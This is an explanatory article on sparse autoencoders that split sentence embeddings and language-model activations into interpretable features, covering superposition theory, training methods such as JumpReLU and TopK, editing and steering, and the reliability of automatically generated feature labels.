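# Splitting text into interpretable features and rebuilding it with edits to meaning

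## What does it mean to split a sentence into features and rebuild it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few reusable parts, called features. Researchers apply SAEs to language models because those models represent text as numbers. Many models can compress a whole sentence into one such list, called an embedding, and some can turn an embedding back into a sentence. The features are often easier for a person to understand than the individual numbers in the embedding. For example, one feature may respond to sailing vocabulary and another to text in French. A researcher who has labeled the features can change the amount of one, turn the altered embedding back into text, and get a sentence with a different meaning.

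Linus Lee, who worked on this at the software company Notion, turned a statement into a question by editing its embedding. The statement begins "Interventions in latent space enable precise and coherent semantic edits to text" and goes on to claim that such edits combine naturally. ("Latent space" is another name for the space of embeddings.) An encoder turned the statement into an embedding, which an SAE can split into a short list of active features. One of the SAE's several thousand features was labelled "Interrogative sentence structure". Lee pushed the embedding towards that feature, and a decoder turned the result into a new sentence. It starts with a stray "Insights into" and continues "how can we make precise changes to the latent space's text output?"

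The edit turned the statement into a question, as intended. But it also made the grammar worse and removed the claim about combining edits, although Lee had asked to change only one feature.

### Vectors, directions and features

A list of numbers like this is a vector, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. One of Lee's models uses 1,024 numbers per sentence, so each sentence is a point in a space with 1,024 axes. A direction in that space specifies how far to move along each axis.

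A language model that writes text produces many more vectors than an embedding model returns. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. A model with twenty layers therefore produces two hundred activations for a ten-token sentence, while an embedding model returns one vector for the whole sentence.

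Researchers look for directions instead of reading the numbers one at a time because single numbers tend to mix unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron (one coordinate of a layer) that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions can separate properties more cleanly. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the word vector for "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and arrived at "queen", as if gender were a direction that the words share. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds that most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, which can pick out a property in a single step if that property lies along a direction.

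Here, a concept is a human idea, such as baking or question form, and a feature is something a method finds in a model. For an SAE, a feature is a direction together with a feature value, the number that gives the feature's strength on a particular input. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and uses "interpretable feature" only when the values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Training produces features whether or not each one matches a concept, so the match always needs checking.

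Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a feature that doesn't depend on the method used to find it. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that would include "cat plus car", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a model has learned but people don't yet understand. They preferred the third, which defines a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

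### Why a small space can hold many features

Text features are sparse, meaning that only a few of the many possible features are active in any one text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline in which Djokovic overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon title. A good embedding of the headline should reveal that the text concerns tennis, names both players, describes a championship match in England and reports a decisive win. The headline has these half a dozen features and none of the thousands of others that a model must be able to express, such as cats or algebraic geometry.

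Sparsity makes superposition possible. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles to one another. If near-right angles are good enough, the room grows enormously. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a bound by drawing directions at random. Measure the overlap of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they coincide. Their argument guarantees that a space of dimension *d* can hold at least

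$$m = e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

directions with every overlap below *μ*. For *d* = 1,024 and *μ* = 0.2, an angle of at least 78 degrees, that comes to about 28,000 directions. Loosen the limit to 0.25 and it comes to about 8.9 million.

When two directions are not quite perpendicular, moving a vector along one also changes the reading along the other. This side effect is called interference. Suppose ten features are active, each at its full strength of 1, and every overlap is just under 0.2. In the worst case, the other nine shift the reading of the tenth by nearly 1.8, which is more than its own value. This is rare, because overlaps between random directions in this space are typically nearer 0.03 and partly cancel. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, and Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions that requires. If a weighted sum must recover every feature, the number of dimensions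 has to grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the number stored. Doubling the number of active features takes about four times as many dimensions, while going from a thousand stored features to a million takes only twice as many. The space can hold so many features because few are active at once, and a text that activated hundreds would use up much of that capacity.

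That shows what is possible, but training might not find it. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to inspect to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

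For full-sized models the evidence is less direct. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them. The geometry of these vectors also explains part of the advantage of larger models, since the squared overlap between crowded vectors shrinks in proportion to one over the dimension. But the number of tokens is known in advance, whereas nobody knows how many features a model holds. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) rely on superposition throughout *Scaling Monosemanticity*, though they call it a useful theory that "still isn't that tested".

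### The equations

If a vector is a sum of a few overlapping directions, the task is to work out which ones. An SAE learns to do so from examples. Let *x* be the vector to split, with *n* numbers in it. The dictionary is the full set of feature directions that the SAE learns, and it has *m* entries, usually many more than *n*. For Lee's model with 1,024 dimensions, *m* is about 8,000. The version that Bricken and colleagues used, and that Lee followed closely, has two steps:

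$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a constant vector *b_d*, scores what remains against *m* learned patterns (the rows of *W_e*), and adds an offset from *b_e* to each score. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero. If the offset is negative, weak matches also become zero, which removes much of the faint interference from neighbouring features. The result *f* is a list of *m* feature values, nearly all of them zero.

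The second line is the decoder. Each column of *W_d* is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature value, sums the products and adds the constant back. The result *x̂* is the reconstruction, and the difference *x* − *x̂* is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts the entries of both matrices and both constants, over a large collection of vectors, to make this quantity small on average:

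$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared error, which is large when the reconstruction is far from the original. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all feature values times a constant *λ* that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each vector over thousands of features. The penalty discourages this because activating a feature then lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty.

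The SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking all its feature values and lengthening its directions to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of every direction. The penalty also lowers the values of features that do belong in the sum, so the SAE systematically underestimates them. This problem is harder to fix, and Templeton and colleagues think it does significant harm.

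Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods for finding features but deliberately chose a simpler one that uses only one matrix and a ReLU. It can handle billions of examples, and they worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the language model itself cannot use.

Because the decoder is a plain sum, changing one feature value from *f_i* to *f_i′* moves the reconstruction by (*f_i′* − *f_i*) times that feature's direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that one can apply this shift to the original vector instead of the reconstruction. This keeps the part of the vector that the SAE failed to explain, so the measured effect of the edit does not include damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

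### Two measures of a good split

Researchers usually describe an SAE by two numbers. The average number of active features, often written L0, is the count of non-zero feature values per input, averaged over many inputs. The fraction of variance explained compares the squared reconstruction error with how much the vectors vary in the first place:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

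Here *x̄* is the average vector and 𝔼 means an average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that always returns *x̄* scores 0.

Templeton and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on the average token, which is under three in ten thousand even for the smallest SAE. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

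A larger *λ* reduces the number of active features but worsens the reconstruction. Even good scores on both measures would not show that the SAE had found the features the model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress this distinction and cite a test on synthetic vectors that researchers had built from 128 known features. An SAE that kept 20 features per input recovered 98.4% of the known features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so a poor choice of how many to keep could go unnoticed. Bricken and colleagues found no single score that satisfied them as a measure of whether a run had gone well, so they relied partly on reading the features themselves.

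### Finished sentences and sentences in progress

Lee's method takes a finished sentence and edits, once, the single vector that represents the whole text. Turning the edited vector back into words requires a text autoencoder, which encodes text into one vector and decodes that vector into text. The natural test is whether the new sentence differs from the original only in the chosen respect.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to change what it writes. It needs no separate decoder, because the language model continues from the altered activations and produces the next token itself. The change usually applies to one token after another and is often done by clamping, which fixes a feature's value at a chosen number regardless of the input. Bricken and colleagues did this with a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81%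 of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they gave their small model the numbers from one to ten and clamped the feature at its highest observed value, the continuations matched their interpretation of the feature. Steering has no original sentence to preserve, only the text the model would otherwise have written, so it is harder to say what an edit should have left unchanged.

The feature dictionaries also differ. An SAE trained on sentence embeddings can learn a feature for a property of the whole sentence, such as opening with "Despite" to signal a contrast. An SAE trained on activations learns from one token's vector at a time, though each vector also carries information about the text before it.

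### From word vectors to Prism

The method builds on sparse dictionary learning, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in the 1990s to model how biological neurons might encode natural images. In the 2010s several groups applied sparse codes to word vectors, arguing in part that people also describe a thing by a few key properties. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to sentences in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*. In one version they rewrote each sentence vector of 500 numbers as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 2,000. In another they built the sparsity into the text autoencoder itself. After training on image captions, one dimension of this autoencoder grouped together sentences about something lying on something else, such as a cat on a suitcase or a man on a beach. They could not make sense of other dimensions.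 The decoder wrote grammatical sentences that drifted in meaning, so two cars parked on a sidewalk became two buses parked on a curb.

Work on SAEs for language models grew quickly in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on activations of 512 and 1,024 numbers from two small models. The features scored higher than single neurons on an automated test of how easily they could be explained, though the advantage was minimal by the final layer. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. That December, Lee began Prism, a project that returned to sentence embeddings with the new SAEs. He already had a decoder for these embeddings, which came from small models he had trained himself. He did most of the work by February 2024 and revised his account in June. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues' work on atomic features reported SAEs with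 512 to 131,072 features for two large embedding models, including Google's gemini-embedding-2.

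## How is a dictionary of features learned from text?

Training an SAE starts with a large collection of vectors. Lee made his from MiniPile, a medium-sized collection of English text. He split the documents into about 31 million sentences and ran each one through Contra, his own embedding model. The SAE then trained only on the resulting vectors, not on the text.

### Prism's recipe

Contra comes in several sizes, with embeddings of 512 to 2,048 numbers. Lee's successful dictionaries have 8 times as many features as the embedding has numbers, or about 4,000 to 16,000. He trained them in batches of 512 to 1,024 sentences and went through the collection twice. The loss levelled off well before the end, but he had to keep training to get features that people could interpret. He was later unsure that repeating the data had helped, and he recommended collecting more sentences instead. By his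 account, the published SAEs of the time had trained on tens of billions of examples.

Researchers call a feature dead if it never activates on any input. A dead feature rarely recovers on its own because ReLU turns its negative scores into zeros. A small change to its weights leaves them at zero, so training gets no signal about which change would help. A strong L1 penalty at the start can kill many features before their directions have become useful. Lee prevented this by raising *λ* gradually from zero to its full value over the first quarter of training. Such a warm-up is now a standard setting in *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's guide to a software library for SAEs.

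He later added Ghost Grads, a technique from Anthropic that gives dead features a training signal of their own, and saw meaningful improvements. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a similar technique on embeddings of scientific abstracts. They counted a feature as dead if it had been inactive for one full pass through the data. During training, they tried to rebuild the reconstruction error from a small number of dead features and added the remaining error to the loss. This pulled the dead features towards patterns the dictionary lacked. None of their finished SAEs had a dead feature.

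Lee also needed a way to tell during training whether a run was going well. The loss and the number of active features were not enough, so he plotted a histogram of the logarithm of each feature's density, the fraction of sentences on which the feature is active. For the SAE with about 8,000 features, the final histogram had a tall spike of dead and extremely rare features, which he could not interpret, and a smaller bump to its right that contained the interpretable ones. He came to treat a prominent bump as the most reliable sign of a good run. The sign is indirect, since a feature can be active at a reasonable rate without matching any concept.

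Lee also trained dictionaries 16, 32 and 64 times as large as the embedding, but could not get good results from them. He suspected that they needed quite different training settings, which he had no time to explore. The amount of data may also have mattered, because the extra features in a larger dictionary have to represent rarer properties. A property that occurs in one sentence in 100,000 has only about 310 examples among 31 million sentences.

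Dictionaries for larger embedding models had more specific features. The smallest model's dictionary had one feature for God, the Bible and Jesus, and another for institutions such as the Catholic Church. The largest model's dictionary had separate features for Bible verses with and without their verse numbers. However, each dictionary was 8 times the size of its embedding, so the larger models also had larger dictionaries, and either difference could explain the extra detail.

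### Alternatives to the L1 penalty

A simple case shows how far the L1 penalty lowers feature values. Suppose a vector contains a single feature of strength *a*, whose direction has length 1. The SAE has to choose the value *f* that minimizes

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at *f* = *a* − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 1, a feature with a true strength of 3 gets a value of 2.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage. The penalty is also awkward to use, because *λ* does not directly set the number of active features. The researcher has to pick a value, train the SAE and count.

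ReLU determines both which features are active and how strong they are. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues split these two tasks between separate parts of the encoder. A gate determines whether a feature is active, and the other part estimates its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pushes the estimated strengths down.

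JumpReLU gets a similar result with a threshold *θ* that the SAE learns for each feature:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier version of the gated work, illustrates the advantage with an example. A feature is present half the time. When it is absent, interference from other features produces readings around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings are around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A cut-off at 1 would keep about 98% of the true readings and remove 84% of the false ones. ReLU can apply that cut-off only by subtracting 1 from every reading, so a reading of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the length of the feature's direction would restore the average, but a reading of 1.5 would then count as 1 and a reading of 2.5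 as 3. JumpReLU applies the same cut-off and leaves all three readings unchanged.

JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with one on the number of active features, so a strong feature is penalized no more than a weak one. In tests on Google's Gemma 2 9B, *Jumping Ahead* (2024) reports that JumpReLU SAEs gave more faithful reconstructions than gated SAEs at every level of sparsity and took less compute to train. The features of both types were about equally interpretable in human and automated evaluations.

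TopK drops the penalty and the shrinkage it causes. It keeps the *k* largest feature values for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher directly chooses how many features are active. But a two-word sentence then gets as many features as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch. With 1,000 sentences and *k* = 64, the SAE keeps the 64,000 largest values in the batch, so one sentence might use 30 features and another 90.

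None of these methods is clearly the best. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) found nearly the same reconstruction error for TopK and JumpReLU, for example 2.758 and 2.745 with about 20 active features. The two methods differed more in how many features stayed alive through training. In one setting, 87.3% did with TopK and 50.8% with JumpReLU.

The number of active features can matter more than the method. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and tested how well a few features could identify known properties of a text. Both types did badly when too few features were active. When too many were active, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK, possibly because its learned thresholds can stay near the right level. The feature directions overlapped least with about 200 active features for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. SAEs on text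 embeddings usually keep far fewer, often 16 to 64. That may be right for them, since an embedding and a token's activation may contain different numbers of features, so a setting that suits one may not suit the other.

*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) objects more generally that each type of SAE assumes something about how a model arranges concepts and can miss concepts arranged differently. TopK, for example, assumes that every input contains the same number of features. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

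### Training on the vector of a whole text

Researchers have obtained a single feature list for a whole text either by training an SAE on the embeddings or by taking each feature's average or maximum value across the tokens.

Like Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained on embeddings. They used an OpenAI model that turns a text into 1,536 numbers, and trained separate TopK dictionaries on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer-science abstracts. Their three main SAEs had 3,072 features with 16 active, 6,144 with 32 active, and 9,216 with 64 active. For a fixed number of active features, doubling the size of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by about 8 to 12%. But the smaller, sparser SAEs did better on an automated test of interpretability, which measured how well a feature's label predicted when it would activate. O'Neill and colleagues think this is because the features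 in these SAEs are broader and easier to identify.

Pochinkov and Darmawan trained a much wider dictionary in *SONAR SAEs*. SONAR is a model from Meta that encodes a sentence as 1,024 numbers and can decode them into text again. Pochinkov and Darmawan first compared JumpReLU, BatchTopK and two gated SAEs on about 10 million SONAR embeddings. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and they tuned all four to have a similar number active. One of the gated SAEs normalizes the gate to fix what they call the "shrink–amplify pathology" of ordinary gated SAEs. They chose BatchTopK for their large SAE, though the notes that accompany the SAEs do not give the scores from the comparison. The large SAE has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active on an average sentence, and took about 32 hours to train on a single A100 GPU.

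Pochinkov and Darmawan's dictionary is 128 times as large as the embedding, twice the ratio of the widest one Lee tried, so dictionaries this wide can be trained. The comparison doesn't explain why Lee's failed, because Pochinkov and Darmawan also used a different embedding model, a different way of enforcing sparsity and different data. They report training on about 1.2 billion tokens from a machine translation collection.

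A dictionary for whole texts gives feature values that do not show where in the text a property occurs, though the embedding may still contain the position. In *Investigating representations in the embedding in SONAR text*, a group of students took a row of filler characters with "dog" in fourth place, replaced "dog" with "cat", and recorded the change in the embedding. When they added this change to the embedding of another text, every "dog" in it became "cat". They then repeated the experiment with a second "dog" in first place, which they left unchanged. The new change affected only the fourth word, so "dog is happy dog now" became "dog is happy cat now".

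The embedding must therefore hold some information about word position, but an SAE may not represent it as a feature. The students also found a change that moved a word one place to the right, but it worked only when the filler characters stayed the same. They found no direction that did this for every sentence. One feature in Pochinkov and Darmawan's dictionary is labeled "sentences that include a lexical item referring to a cat". It can show that a sentence mentions a cat, but not whether the cat chased the dog or the dog chased the cat.

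### Averaging the features of the tokens

Many embedding models compute a sentence's embedding by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, used this to trace the embedding back to individual tokens. Suppose a sentence has *T* tokens, and the vector *x_t* of each token is approximately a sum of feature directions *d_k* with values *z_{t,k}*. Then the sentence's embedding *s* is

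$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t \approx \sum_k \bar{z}_k\, d_k, \qquad \bar{z}_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,k}$$

Averaging the feature values gives a feature list for the averaged vector, so sentences don't need a separate SAE. A researcher can look up the tokens that each entry comes from.

Unlike an ordinary SAE, the dictionary in their experiments learned to predict grammatical labels as well as to rebuild token vectors. Its training text was 20,000 sentences sampled from the Brown corpus of American English. For the smallest of three embedding models, the best version had only 64 features, with 5 active per token. For one feature, 92% of its tokens were adjectives that modify a noun. Another responded mostly to numbers and a third to surnames. Tehenan and colleagues measured how much each feature contributed to the sentence's embedding by multiplying its average value by how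 closely its direction aligned with the embedding. Nouns, verbs and proper names contributed most, while punctuation contributed little. The grammatical features are partly a product of training on grammatical labels, so an SAE trained without labels might not find the same ones.

Averaging also hides how a feature's values are distributed across tokens. In a ten-token text, a feature with a value of 0.5 at every token has the same average as one with a value of 5 at one token and 0 at the rest. Long texts make this worse, since a single value of 5 averages only 0.01 over 500 tokens.

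Averaging the tokens' feature lists discards their order, although the result can keep some information about word order because each token's vector also reflects its context. In "the dog bit the man", one token may activate features for "dog" and "subject", and another may activate features for "man" and "object". The averaged list contains all four features but doesn't show that "dog" goes with "subject". "The man bit the dog" could give the same list, unless the dictionary has a feature for a dog as the subject.

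Tehenan and colleagues also noticed that early tokens seemed to activate fewer informative features than later ones. They suspect this is because later tokens carry more context. That explanation is doubtful for their smallest model, which is based on BERT, an encoder in which every token's vector can draw on the whole sentence.

### Using a language model as a reader

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use no embedding model. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B, a language model they use only to read the text, and record the feature values of an SAE on its 50th layer. The interpretability company Goodfire trained this SAE on chatbot conversations. It has 65,536 features, of which about 121 are active at a time. For each feature, they keep the highest value across all tokens, a step called max-pooling. The documents can come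 from any source, so they can compare the outputs of models whose activations are not public.

Max-pooling preserves a brief but strong signal that averaging would dilute. But it discards how often and where the feature was active, so a review with one sarcastic remark can look the same as a review that is sarcastic throughout. The highest values also come from different tokens, so adding up the corresponding directions does not rebuild any vector that the language model computed. The list is therefore useful for analysing text, but a decoder cannot turn it back into a sentence.

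To find differences between two collections of text, Jiang and colleagues compare how often each feature occurs in them. They first tested this on collections with known differences. A language model rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, scoring 1 for the same property and 0.5 for a related one. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. They then compared the chatbot Grok 4 with nine other leading models of the time. The share of responses that clarified ambiguities was 20 percentage points higher for Grok 4, and the share that invited further interaction was 46 points higher. Asking a language model to find such differences directly used 2 to 8 times as many tokens, and the differences it found were smaller on average. These results depend on the judgement of the language models that checked them.

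The features can also reveal properties that tend to occur together. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the planted connections. A language model given the same collection found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

They used the same method on 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open chat model. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) in the prompts occurred together with features for "hope" in the responses. This was because many of the mathematical answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", the result of a formatting instruction to the model that had generated them. From this the researchers could predict that Tulu 3 had learned to use the sentence, and they could test the prediction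 without relying on the SAE by giving the model new prompts. They found that Tulu 3 did use it, most often for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes for programming questions too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model, never used it.

For grouping documents, the main advantage of features is that the user can choose what the groups are based on. Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems and kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The solutions then fell into groups by style. Some used words such as "first" and "then", some used "so" and "since", and others went straight through the calculations. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times, and so did an embedding model instructed to focus on reasoning. But the stylistic groups were less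 distinct. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the groups put 55 to 75% of the solutions back in the right stylistic group, compared with over 93% for two of the three subject groups from ordinary embeddings.

In searches for texts with a given property, the SAE features matched or outperformed the alternatives on most of six collections. For the search "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE features returned a text that repeated itself in French. The advantage was larger for chatbot responses and similar text, which resembled the SAE's training data. The features require more computation than an ordinary embedding because every document has to pass through a large language model.

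The search depends on labels as well as features, because it compares the words of the query with each feature's label. When Jiang and colleagues relabeled the same features using chatbot conversations and general web text, the results improved on collections of similar text.

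## How do the features get their names, and can the names be trusted?

Training gives a feature a direction but no name. A researcher could name it by reading the sentences on which it is most active, but doing this for thousands of features would take too long. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to automate this kind of work, though for neurons rather than SAE features. They gave GPT-4 short texts with a neuron's value at each token, and it wrote a brief explanation of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI released explanations for every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and warned that they were imperfect.

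Lee used a similar method for sentences. For each feature, he showed GPT-4 up to 50 of the sentences with the highest feature values, along with sentences on which the feature was inactive. He asked for the most specific attribute that all the active sentences shared and none of the inactive ones had. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, then a description, then a short label. The inactive sentences help rule out labels that are accurate but too general to be useful. For example, fifty sentences about baking are probably all in English, but "in English" can be ruled out as the label if some inactive sentences are in English too.

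Names can also come from existing categories, such as the tags on Stack Exchange questions, and *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates descriptions from the features' own representations. But most labels come from examples, partly because this method has become cheap. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Checking the labels can cost more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, including $45 on scoring.

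### Two ways to score a label

One way to test a label is to predict feature values from it. In the method of Bills and colleagues, a language model reads the label and a text, but not the true values, and guesses the value at each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses *â_t* and the true values *a_t*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

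The bars mark averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in line with the true values, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every guess by ten doesn't change the score, so the model has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

An embedding has only one value per feature for the whole text, so its labels are simpler to test. O'Neill and colleagues used two models. The Interpreter, GPT-4o, wrote a label based on the five abstracts with the highest feature values and some random inactive ones. The Predictor, the cheaper GPT-4o mini, used the label to rate its confidence that the feature would be active in a new abstract, from −1 to +1. It did this for three active and three inactive abstracts per feature, and the score was the correlation between its confidence and the correct answers. The median score was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astrophysics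 dictionaries and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science. Six abstracts per feature are very few, so the medians are better evidence about a whole dictionary than about any one label. The test also treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one.

Lee's score is cheaper still, and he called it normalized aggregate scoring. GPT-4 estimates what percentage of the active sentences fit the description, then does the same for the inactive sentences. The score is the difference:

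$$\text{score} = p_{\text{active}} - p_{\text{inactive}}$$

Suppose the label "sweet treats and baking" fits 92% of the active sentences and 2% of the inactive ones. Its score is 0.92 − 0.02 = 0.90. The label "coherent English sentences" might fit 95% of the active sentences but also 90% of the inactive ones, so it would score only 0.05. Lee added the subtraction because GPT-4 often produced labels like this, usually for features with no obvious interpretation. The score let him compare training runs by counting the features above a threshold such as 0.9, without reading the labels. He found that it agreed with his own judgement, though he did not measure how closely.

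A label can still be too broad and score well. For example, a feature might be active only on sentences about shipwrecks but have the label "ships and sailing". The label would fit every active sentence and perhaps 1% of a random set of inactive ones, so it would score 0.99. The test would reveal the mistake only if the inactive set included sentences about ships that aren't wrecked. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) therefore uses inactive sentences chosen for their similarity to the active ones. It reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad and that this harder test exposes biases in existing methods.

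A label can also score 0.90 when few of the sentences it fits activate the feature. Suppose the baking feature is active on one sentence in 1,000. In a million sentences, the label fits 920 of the 1,000 that activate the feature and 2% of the other 999,000, or 19,980. Fewer than one in 20 of the sentences that fit the label therefore activate the feature, and someone who used it to find every sentence about baking would miss most of them.

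### High scores without the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests without seeing the label. He looked at fuzzing, a common test in which a language model reads a label and a text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels. In the tests for one GPT-2 SAE, the software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the active texts and 3.6 in the inactive ones.

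Counting the marks was therefore enough to tell most of the texts apart. A rule that counted them reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The rule required knowing how many marks the software put on inactive texts, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

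The score is a poor grade for the label, because a rule that ignores the label scores higher. The language models did not seem to be counting marks themselves, and Chen did not find that the rankings of features were wrong. He also built a test without these clues and gave it to a different scoring model. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true values when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given a label from another feature. So the labels carried information, but much less than the original scores suggested. Comparisons with deliberately bad SAEs give another reason for caution. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for SAEs with partly random components and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

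Lee and O'Neill and colleagues scored whole texts with no marked tokens, so this shortcut was not available. Other differences between the active and inactive texts, such as length, could still affect the scores.

### Labels depend on the examples

A feature active on one in 1,000 of Lee's 31 million sentences is active on about 31,000 of them. GPT-4 received at most 50 of these, the top 0.16%. The feature may respond to something broader or quite different at lower values, where most of the sentences that interest a user will fall. Lee recognised this limitation and hoped to fix it in a larger project.

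A better sample is fairly easy to draw. To label each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of its strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of its non-zero values. It then tested the labels on a separate set of articles, with up to 50 active examples, 50 random inactive ones and 50 inactive ones where a feature with a similar direction was active. Two language models each wrote labels and tested the other's.

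Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that even with a well-chosen sample, the apparent meaning of a neuron could change completely with the collection of text the sample came from. They embedded about 625,000 sentences from four sources using BERT and looked at the sentences with the highest values for individual neurons. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. The top sentences from novels described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who looked at only one source would have confidently given the neuron a single meaning. Across the four sources, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

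Bolukbasi and colleagues called this the interpretability illusion. Two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of the sets of ten sentences for neurons, 82% of those for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of those drawn at random. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the embeddings. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection occupies its own region of the space and has different sentences at its edge.

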